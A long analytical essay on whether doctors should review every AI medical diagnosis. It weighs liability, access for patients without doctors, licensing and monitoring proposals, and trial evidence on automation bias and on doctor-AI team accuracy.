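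This account explains well who should prevent errors, but it is less convincing about who gets the blame, because the doctor remains responsible for the decision even if the hospital has neglected its own duties. Holding her responsible is fair if she has enough time and information, and the authority to reject the result. If she doesn't, the patient can blame her for signing, but her signature doesn't make the diagnosis any safer, and it would be fairer to hold the hospital or the manufacturer responsible.

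Malpractice insurers also have an interest in who is responsible, since they pay when a doctor is liable. They have mostly treated AI as another tool. A typical policy covers a doctor's carelessness, whether in misreading a scan herself or in accepting a program's misreading. Cover may be less certain if she used software not approved for medical use, depending on the policy's wording.

Insurers in other fields have become more cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. These policies usually don't cover malpractice, but if malpractice insurers adopted similar exclusions, a doctor might have to pay personally for an AI error she had little chance of catching.

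Insurance can also make it easier to do without the doctor's signature. Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, obtained a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself. If insurers sold such policies for diagnosis as well, the woman with the burst fallopian tube could be compensated even though no doctor had approved her diagnosis, but she would still need someone to explain what went wrong.

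### A diagnosis is also a conversation

A 35-year-old teacher has had blurred vision and numbness in one leg, and a scan leads to a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. She may want to know whether she will need a wheelchair and whether she can still have children. She may be too shocked to ask, and somebody has to notice that.

The ethics commission argues that diagnosis involves emotions and values as well as technical steps, and that trust between doctors and patients rests on these. It also warns of "computer paternalism", in which automated recommendations bypass the patient's informed decision. Deborah Christen, a cancer specialist at the university hospital in Aachen, says that when a patient arrives with a diagnosis from an AI, doctors should assess it in light of the patient's situation and explain why they think it fits or doesn't. In her view, a chat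 with an AI cannot replace this conversation.

Surveys give her some support. In a survey by the German insurer Debeka, only 5.2 percent of respondents thought AI made sense as a patient's first point of contact, and 27.1 percent expressly rejected it for cancer diagnoses, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI im Gesundheitswesen* (2026). But in a survey by the digital industry association Bitkom, 15 percent trusted a chatbot more than medical staff on medical information, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Chatbots*. A third of users found chatbots' answers easier to understand than doctors' explanations.

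The Bundesärztekammer cites a study of 100 common questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease, in which language models answered correctly slightly more often than doctors and could come across as more empathetic. Answering common questions is easier than telling the teacher about her illness, but the study weakens the claim that patients find empathy only in people.

A better reason for a clinician to talk with the patient is that patients often can't use a correct answer on their own. Braune cited figures in which language models were right 95 percent of the time, but only 34.5 percent of users used the answers correctly. A doctor or nurse can ask what the patient has understood and what she plans to do next.

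Trust also depends on whose interests an adviser serves. In the Bundesärztekammer's *GeDIG* (2026), its president, Klaus Reinhardt, argues that Germany assigns treatment to doctors because they are qualified, take no instructions on medical decisions and are committed only to their patients' welfare. He fears that automated recommendations from insurers would unsettle patients without any medical benefit. Insurers have costs to consider, but doctors also earn money from some of the tests and treatments they recommend, and the association is defending its members' role. In October it supported, in principle, searching patients' records for health risks, provided that doctors and their organisations were in charge. They could be in charge of such a system without a doctor checking each warning it sends.

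The teacher needs to talk with a person, whoever or whatever made the diagnosis. A neurologist could explain a diagnosis that software had made and nobody had checked, though she would struggle to answer questions about a scan she hadn't looked at. A doctor who signs a message drafted by g-AMIE has reviewed the diagnosis, but the patient still receives only a written message, which may be enough for a bladder infection but not for multiple sclerosis.

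Time doctors spend reviewing diagnoses is also time they can't spend talking to patients. Software could free some of their time by taking over paperwork, but Mina Luetkens, who runs the organisation Patients4Digital, warned at the DGIM's press conference that time saved on documentation doesn't automatically become time for conversation.

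## The case for supervising the system instead of every case

Two groups oppose mandatory review of every case, for different reasons. Critics of human oversight think a required check protects patients so poorly that it mainly helps unsafe software into use. Advocates of wider access worry that people who have no doctor will go undiagnosed if a doctor must check every diagnosis. Both groups want more supervision of the system as a whole, but the critics would keep out many programs that the access advocates would allow.

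### A requirement people cannot meet

The critics draw on Green (2021), who surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

The policies assume that an official who sees a wrong result will recognise the error and override it. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people mostly can't do this. A government that requires oversight anyway is relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

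The safeguard then makes it easier to justify a flawed algorithm. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose maker keeps its method secret, when they sentence offenders. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and ruled that the score may not determine the sentence. If judges can't tell when the score is wrong, their freedom to depart from it protects defendants much less than the ruling suggests.

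Suppose a health authority would accept at most 10 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and a program makes 40. The authority would reject it as an autonomous product. The manufacturer then adds a doctor's check, and everyone assumes that doctors catch nine errors in ten, which would leave 4. If doctors catch only three in ten, 28 remain, and the authority has approved a program it would have rejected without the check.

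Finally, the policy shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the official who was supposed to stop the algorithm. This is Elish's moral crumple zone, but in Green's account the law itself creates it.

A doctor who catches 12 errors in 40 is better than no doctor if the hospital would use the program anyway. If the hospital uses the program only because a doctor checks it, the fair comparison is with care without the program. If doctors working alone make 50 errors per 1,000, the program with its weak check is still an improvement, and the authority's limit was too strict.

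Green wants governments to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, not simply to remove the human overseers. An agency would first have to show that it should use an algorithm for the decision at all, which depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency proposes human oversight, it would have to provide evidence that the oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve these justifications democratically.

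A hospital could provide the evidence by planting known errors in AI drafts and counting how many its doctors catch. Democratic approval is harder to apply to medicine. A city council can debate a few welfare algorithms, but the FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026 (Price, 2026, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*).

### Doctors as the last line of defence

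Price (2025), a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes a similar argument about doctors in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*. The paper describes three layers of control: national bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that buys the program, and the clinician in the room, who has to catch whatever the regulator and the hospital miss.

A doctor who reviews one case at a time is badly placed to detect some flaws in an algorithm. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) recounts one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers had developed it but failed elsewhere. It had learned features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor at another hospital can't discover that from one X-ray.

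*Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* analysis (Toro-Tobon, 2026), describes the pressure on a doctor who disagrees with the AI. An endocrinologist judges a lump in a patient's thyroid gland to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer. She has the authority to reject the result, but accepting it is quicker and legally safer for her.

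The critics disagree about the remedy. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that would keep clinicians involved but give them the knowledge of the system, time to assess its results, authority to challenge them and practical way to intervene that they need. In the *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) argues that communities should have the power to suspend harmful systems and that liability should move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the systems.

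Price argues that while clinicians remain in the loop, hospitals should tell them exactly what their job is, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is different from verifying it. In the long run, he wants the FDA to test programs in conditions with little clinical oversight, and experts to audit random samples once a program is in use.

### When there is no doctor to do the checking

Price also argues that requiring a doctor's review can limit access to care. In an interview with Michigan Law, he describes a tool that could do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to double-check its answers, which makes it useless in a town without one.

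Some towns have limited access to a doctor. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes live in a region where an eye doctor can check only 200 images a year, and 100 of them have eye damage. A program detects the damage with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. If the doctor must check every result, only 200 people can be screened, and about 20 of them will have eye damage. If the program can clear people without a doctor's review, all 1,000 can be screened. The program will flag 80 people with eye damage and 90 without it, and the doctor will have time to check all 170.

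The region then finds 80 people with eye damage instead of at most 20. Another 20 get a false all-clear. Most of them would not have been examined anyway, so the all-clear harms them mainly if it leads them to ignore symptoms they would otherwise have taken to a doctor.

Zikry, the emergency doctor, argues in the Los Angeles Times that many Americans are "choosing between AI and nothing". He has treated patients who ran out of essential medicines, and others whose urinary infections had spread to the kidneys because nobody treated them in time. He discloses that he is a medical director at the AI care company Counsel Health.

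Federal officials also point to the shortage. Mehmet Oz, who runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, said in March that his agency was discussing how to bring AI agents to "every beneficiary" by the end of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review. He cited a lack of rural doctors. Amy Gleason became convinced when her daughter uploaded 16 years of medical records to ChatGPT, which suggested a different illness from the one her doctors had diagnosed. The new assessment got her daughter into a clinical trial. Because her daughter already had doctors, the case supports using AI for a second opinion more than it supports care without a doctor.

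Companies make the argument most boldly. Martin Varsavsky founded Certuma after waiting weeks for a dermatologist, and wants its chatbot to be the first independent AI physician the FDA approves. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a main funder of Certuma, also backs the Cicero Institute, whose model bills would let such products practise medicine. The Utah prescription company Doctronic, which also sees an opportunity in Washington, raised $65 million over the past year.

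The shortage of doctors is real, regardless of who profits from addressing it. Financial interests matter more when a company or its investors vouch for the software, because they profit if a state accepts their claims, and patients could be harmed if those claims are wrong.

A related argument would apply even where doctors are plentiful. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and others predict that AI alone will outperform doctors who use AI at the thinking part of medicine, because doctors will introduce errors when they correct it. Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) reports that Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and that his son Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care provider. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven", since the studies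 behind it didn't take place in real medical practice. Emanuel accepts that more studies in real practice are needed.

John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, insists in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians must stay in the loop. He asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His example doesn't address the access argument, because a patient in an emergency room has already reached a doctor.

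A better objection is that people without a doctor are seldom left with nothing. They can search the internet, ask a pharmacist or, as a last resort, go to an emergency room. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had 1,200 volunteers pose as patients and found that chatbots were essentially no better than Google at guiding them to the right decision. The study tested OpenAI and Meta models that are now well behind the best, but it made the right comparison. A company that wants to serve people without doctors should show that they do better with its product than with whatever they use now.

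### What would take the place of the check

Most of these papers call for some supervision of the software after its release. Their proposals overlap a good deal, and the bladder infection chatbot shows how they might work together.

The chatbot would have a defined scope, such as diagnosing only women with typical symptoms who aren't pregnant and have no fever or back pain. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) cites an acne trial in Utah where the AI can choose only from a fixed list of creams and similar treatments, not pills.

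Before releasing the software, the company would need evidence from patients. Mesko asks for studies that follow patients forward in time and find results at least comparable to established care. Zikry wants independent testers to produce the evidence and to attack the software, because researchers recently manipulated a prescription service into tripling an opioid dose. A trial with honest patients would not reveal that weakness.

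The chatbot would have to refer a woman with a fever to a doctor. Mesko's example is a patient who has taken the same medicine for years but whose kidneys have recently got worse. Referral works only for warning signs that the chatbot asks about or finds in the record, so testers would have to include patients who mention their fever only when asked.

After release, the operator would keep measuring how patients fare. It could call a random sample of women a week later and send some of them for a urine test. Alon Bergman, a health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the university's research institute Penn LDI that each health system must also test a program on its own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, as proof that a vendor's good results may not hold elsewhere.

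Someone also has to be accountable for the service. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would create a new type of state-licensed provider to fill that role. The company behind the chatbot would legally resemble a clinic more than a software seller, and insurers could pay it.

The last safeguard is the power to withdraw permission, and the proposals differ most on this point. The Cicero Institute's later *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) sets up a board of technologists and clinicians, which needs a two-thirds majority to pass any rule restricting what AI may do or limiting market entry. On a board of nine, four members could block a restriction that the other five considered urgent. The board might still suspend a single product by simple majority, since a suspension isn't necessarily a rule. But the bill makes it harder to tighten the rules than to relax them,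 which is an odd choice for a technology nobody has used this way before. Cicero also offers a version without a governing board, and the *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for US states, makes its board purely advisory.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

The most detailed proposals borrow from the training of doctors. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), which Penn LDI summarises, Eric Bressman and three co-authors suggest that an AI system should pass national examinations and then work under supervision at selected hospitals, as doctors do in residency. Its licence would cover particular tasks, patients and degrees of autonomy. It would take updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke the licence.

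The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when the AI works under a restricted licence or on riskier tasks, while the developer would be liable when it handles lower-risk tasks with more autonomy. This would address much of the critics' complaint, because doctors would no longer be blamed for decisions they hadn't supervised.

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel add specific requirements in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, then treat a set number of patients under clinicians' review. A licence for a rural health centre might let the AI take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed.

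AI has been passing the examinations for years, so they will exclude few leading models, and the supervised period matters more. To be 95 percent sure that a program makes a dangerous error in fewer than one case in 1,000, a regulator would need about 3,000 supervised cases without a single such error, because a program with exactly that error rate would make none in 3,000 cases about 5 percent of the time. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 250 hours. That is manageable once, but a company that changes its model every few months would have to repeat much of the work.

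If Green and Price are right about human checks, a supervised period in which clinicians only approve drafts would make an error-prone program look accurate. The reviewers would have to examine patients independently, or follow them long enough to learn who was ill.

Bergman argues that giving AI full autonomy over a defined part of care is the only way to expand capacity, because AI that assists doctors is still limited by the number of doctors. This claim is too strong, since more doctors and nurses would also add capacity, and in the eye example a doctor who checks only alarms helps find four times as many people with eye damage.

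Other proposals match the amount of oversight to the possible harm. Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, suggest such guidelines for Europe, enforceable through medical device certification. They don't think a person must check every AI output, but they count diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions among the high-stakes uses that call for a human in the loop. Their proposal would exempt administrative software from case-by-case review and leave the German rule on diagnosis largely intact.

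The Cicero bill instead sorts by condition, from preventive to critical. But a patient's condition is unknown until someone diagnoses it. If the AI mistakes a lung cancer patient's cough for a cold, it also puts the patient in the tier with the least oversight. Sorting patients by symptoms and age before the AI diagnoses them is safer, although it sends many people with harmless coughs to a doctor.

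### Harm that comes to light late or never

System-level supervision usually detects errors only after they have reached patients. For this reason, STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares the supervisor to a school principal who doesn't know about a problem until a student turns up at the office.

How long auditors take to detect a rise in errors depends on the error rate and the number of cases they check. Suppose a program diagnoses 1,000 patients a day, and an update doubles its error rate from 1 to 2 percent. Auditors who check 100 random cases a day will now find about two errors a day instead of one, but finding two in a day was not unusual even at the old rate. After nine days they will have found about 18 errors instead of 9. If the error rate had not changed, they would find at least that many only about once in 200 times. By then the program will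 have misdiagnosed about 90 more patients than it would have at the old rate.

This assumes that the auditors recognise the errors they see. If the program has missed early cancers, it may take a year for anyone to find out, and at the same rate 3,650 additional patients would be affected. A company can limit the harm by releasing an update to a few practices first.

Some errors never enter the data. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports on 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023 in the FDA's database of harmful events and malfunctions. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 percent of the reports. These devices weren't necessarily the worst, since their makers may have been more diligent about reporting. None of the reports gave the location of the event. Two recorded deaths, but both descriptions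 indicated that the death was unrelated to the device.

The categories also fit poorly. About 91 percent of the reports described a "malfunction", but a program that does worse on older patients, or on a new hospital's patients, may be running as designed. Price recounts that programs that predict sepsis became much less accurate when the coronavirus pandemic changed who was in hospital in 2020, although nobody had altered the programs. Neither clinicians nor patients have to report problems to the FDA. Manufacturers submit almost 97 percent of the reports on medical devices, and almost a third of reports arrive late.

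Better monitoring could fix some of this, but US insurers rarely reimburse the cost, and a rural clinic that has lost its doctors is unlikely to have a statistician to do the monitoring. Bergman therefore proposes that Congress create a federal office to oversee clinical AI, funded by fees from developers.

Dropping case-by-case review also removes a source of data. When doctors review every diagnosis, each correction marks a possible error, and a manufacturer can collect thousands of these corrections. An operator without reviewers has to pay for audits to get the same information. This is a reason to keep reviewing every case during a new program's first months, even if the reviewers miss many errors.

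### Who would get the unsupervised care

Wachter expects doctors with AI to provide the best care and AI alone to become medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors quote and reject this prediction because they expect AI alone to provide better care, in which case wealthy patients will want it too. But if Wachter is right, a rule that allows autonomous AI where doctors are scarce will give rural and poor patients cheaper but worse care.

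Both sides argue on behalf of these patients. The Cicero Institute argues that without a licence, AI companies have to charge patients directly, which excludes people who can't pay. Abulibdeh points out that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that constant human oversight is unrealistic and may add to the risk. But Abulibdeh also warns that AI can amplify existing inequalities on an unprecedented scale.

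The warning has a technical basis. According to Price, developers can more easily collect data at large university hospitals than at small rural clinics, and programs typically do worse on patients unlike those in their training data. He cites a study of 903 FDA-authorised devices in which fewer than one in three reported results by sex and fewer than one in four by age. Autonomous AI might therefore be used first on the patients its developers know least about. A regulator could require separate results for the people a program is meant to serve, but the company would then have to run trials in places with hardly any doctors to confirm the diagnoses.

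Autonomous AI could make a shortage of doctors permanent, although advocates of access usually describe it as a remedy. A county with a licensed AI service has less reason to spend money on attracting a doctor. A licence could last only as long as the shortage, but few investors would fund a service that had to close once the county recruited enough doctors.

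## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

A doctor who reviews an AI diagnosis can correct an error, but she can also make a false override, replacing a correct result with a wrong one. Whether her review reduces the total number of errors depends on the share of cases in which the AI is wrong (e), the share of those errors that she corrects (d), and the share of correct results that she wrongly overturns (f). She removes an error in e × d of all cases and adds one in (1 − e) × f of them, so her review helps only when

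e × d > (1 − e) × f.

As an illustration with hypothetical numbers, suppose a doctor reviews 10,000 cases, corrects 60 percent of the AI's errors and overturns 1 percent of its correct results. If the AI errs in 2 percent of cases, it makes 200 errors. The doctor corrects 120 of them, leaving 80, but also overturns 98 of the 9,800 correct results, so patients receive 178 wrong diagnoses instead of 200. If the AI errs in only 0.5 percent of cases, it makes 50 errors. The doctor corrects 30 but overturns about 100 correct results, so wrong diagnoses rise from 50 to about 120.

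The doctor is equally skilled in both cases, but with a more accurate AI she has fewer errors to correct and more correct results that she could wrongly change. With these values of d and f, her review stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below f ÷ (d + f), or about 1.6 percent.

The formula counts all errors equally, but they differ in severity. If the 30 errors she corrects are missed cancers and the 100 she adds are unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want the review. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, her review still reduces overall harm if the errors she corrects are on average more than about 3.3 times as harmful as those she adds. The errors she adds can also be the more harmful ones, for instance if she dismisses true cancer alarms because she has seen so many false ones.

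### Experiments with wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had made it up. To build trust, they made the first ten ratings correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

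Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of such studies, reports that when the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 percent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent.

The radiologists corrected between 20 and 46 percent of the AI's wrong suggestions (d) and departed from close to 20 percent of its correct ones (f). Some of those departures may have been small, because BI-RADS has several neighbouring categories. If these rates held across the 40 test images, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62 percent right and the very experienced ones about 71 percent. Copying every suggestion would have given 70 percent.

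These figures show that even very experienced radiologists can follow a wrong suggestion more often than not. They don't measure how radiologists perform in a clinic. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is more often than any real product is wrong, and nobody's health depended on the answers.

A program can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 percent alone but only 39 percent with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

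Language models are harder for a reviewer to check because they give a diagnosis with reasons instead of a mark or a number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

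Doctors given unaltered recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for doctors given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. This gap understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because it includes the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group's accuracy was about 29 percentage points lower on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen the errors.

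The researchers in these experiments invented the errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead used errors that an AI program had actually made. The team's program, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. The version they tested on doctors ran on Llama-4 Scout, an openly available model. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone and then again after reading CORA's answer and its sources.

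The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts also make it possible to work out d and f:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The doctors corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors (d = 34 percent) and gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA had right (f = 10 percent). They made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA. CORA improved the doctors' answers a great deal, but their review would have made CORA's answers worse, because CORA alone made only 92 errors.

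Nearly all the false overrides came from doctors who had already given a wrong answer and stuck to it. A doctor who starts from a finished draft, as with g-AMIE, has no earlier answer to defend. She may overturn fewer correct drafts but also catch fewer wrong ones.

Pathologists did worse in another experiment. They estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25 percent of a tissue sample, a threshold that can matter for further testing. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that in 560 assessments with AI support, the pathologists changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38.

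Doctors sometimes make the same error as an AI without seeing its suggestion, so automation bias doesn't explain every shared error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. A program built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they saw the suggestion and 38.8 percent of the time if they didn't.

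The difference could be due to chance, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the program. But the doctors behind the 38.8 percent figure could not have been following the AI. They found the same cases misleading, so even a reviewer with no automation bias would have missed many of the program's errors.

Some evidence from real patients is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot used before patients saw a specialist. The researchers couldn't tell the notes of specialists who had PreA's assessments from those of colleagues who worked without them, which suggests the specialists weren't copying the chatbot. However, these specialists examined the patients themselves, which makes it much easier to resist a wrong suggestion than reading a transcript does.

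### Doctors alone, AI alone and both together

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was the first trial to cast serious doubt on the idea that a doctor and a language model, by correcting each other, will do better together than either does alone. In the trial, 50 US doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those with only the usual reference works scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

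A common explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use GPT-4 well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore instructed it to act as a colleague. It analysed the case, compared its list of diagnoses with the doctor's, and explained where and why they disagreed. This worked much better than in the 2024 trial, which used the same cases. The 70 doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary reference works and 82 or 85 percent with the program, depending on whether they or the program went first. They still didn't beat the program alone, which averaged 87 percent.

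*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, and counted how often the right diagnosis was among a doctor's top three. In 178 cases the doctor started with a wrong answer and then saw a correct one from GPT-5. The doctors corrected themselves in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93.

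Bentegeac and colleagues also report that doctors changed only 1 of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appears to count all initially correct answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so the trial provides little evidence about how well doctors resist bad advice.

| Trial | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
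| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with CORA | 71% | 83% | 88%, calculated from their counts |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | not reported |

The trials measured different things, so the percentages can be compared only within a row. In every row, doctors did better with AI than without it, though the gain in the 2024 trial was negligible. In the four trials with a figure for the AI alone, the AI scored highest.

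Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments in many fields. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, which summarises their results, people with AI outperformed people alone in 85 percent of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that combining the two improved results where people had been better than the AI, and worsened them where the AI had been better.

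When a reviewer who is worse at a task than the AI disagrees with it, she is usually the one who is wrong. To improve on the AI's results, she has to recognise the smaller number of disagreements in which she is right.

Emanuel and his co-authors use this evidence in their *JAMA* essay to argue that AI alone will soon provide better care. One weakness of the argument is that most of these trials give the doctor and the AI exactly the same information. A written case already contains everything that somebody considered relevant. A family doctor may also know that her patient's wife has just died, and these trials cannot show how much such knowledge helps. They are a fairly good model, though, of a doctor in another city who sees only a transcript. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports another simulation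 in which AI outperformed general physicians. In an earlier comparison with Microsoft's program, the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

The evidence on doctors using AI is more favourable for tasks in which the software points to something the doctor can easily check. Sánchez cites a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients in which software marked possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the screen during the examination. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. A doctor checking a diagnosis of a rare kidney disease, by contrast, has to redo much of the reasoning.

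But software that draws attention to a spot doesn't help every reader. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI was more accurate than most of them, yet its assistance didn't improve their average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the researchers attribute this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's results too little weight.

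None of these trials used the best models available today. GPT-4 is several generations old, and GPT-5 and Llama-4 Scout also have more capable successors. The AI-alone scores therefore probably understate how well current models would do on the same cases. It is harder to predict how well doctors would review the newer models' diagnoses. When e is lower, false overrides do more harm, and the remaining errors may be harder to recognise because the easy ones have gone.

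### Why errors get past the reviewer

People who have seen an answer tend to judge the evidence in relation to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis of "strained muscle" before the transcript will look for signs of a strained muscle. If she had read the transcript first, she might have thought of a blood clot.

AI programs can also anchor on a doctor's diagnoses. Everett and colleagues told their program to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. Yet in a sample of cases where the doctor had entered her diagnoses first, the program's list contained all three of them 48 percent of the time. When the program went first, its list contained all three diagnoses of a doctor with the same case only 3 percent of the time. When an AI agrees with diagnoses a doctor has already entered, it may just be repeating them.

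An AI's wrong answer is more convincing when the sources it cites seem to support it. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, doctors judged whether each source CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

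The doctors read the sources, and a supporting source was generally a good sign. CORA was right on 93 percent of the questions where most of the doctors saw one and on 66 percent of the others, a large difference, though the numbers are small. Their method of checking was sensible, but they missed CORA's mistake because it came with evidence that looked real.

The effect may come from advice in general more than from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. If that is right, replacing the AI with a colleague would not solve the problem, because a doctor who sees a colleague's diagnosis will miss errors for the same reason.

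Rare errors are harder to find than common ones, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed in a 2013 study without AI. They added images with known cancers to the routine workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancers are rare, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of them. In a test where half the images showed cancer, readers missed 12 percent of the same cancers. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a finding.

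The same thing probably happens when errors in AI drafts are rare. Most experiments on automation bias use suggestions that are wrong a third or half of the time, so participants have plenty of chances to become suspicious. A doctor whose program is wrong once in 200 cases has far fewer such chances. This suggests d is lower in practice than in the experiments, though a doctor with a real patient may take more care than a volunteer with a test case.

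Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes clinicians miss more of the AI's mistakes. In the pathology experiment, pathologists gave up correct judgements in about 7 percent of assessments with or without time pressure, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. How hard an answer is to check may matter more. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. Having too little time has much the same effect as a difficult check, because in both cases the only quick option is to accept the draft.

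Doctors can also trust AI too little. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the question found "algorithm aversion", in which people override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than they are. Highly trained experts do this most. Doctors accept wrong results and reject correct ones for the same reason, which is that they have difficulty telling when the program is wrong. If a doctor can't tell, more trust lowers both d and f, and less trust raises both.

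### Monitoring and the loss of skill

Engineers ran into these problems with factory automation long before AI was used for diagnosis. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automated industrial processes because they considered human operators unreliable, then expected the same operators to monitor the automation and step in when it failed.

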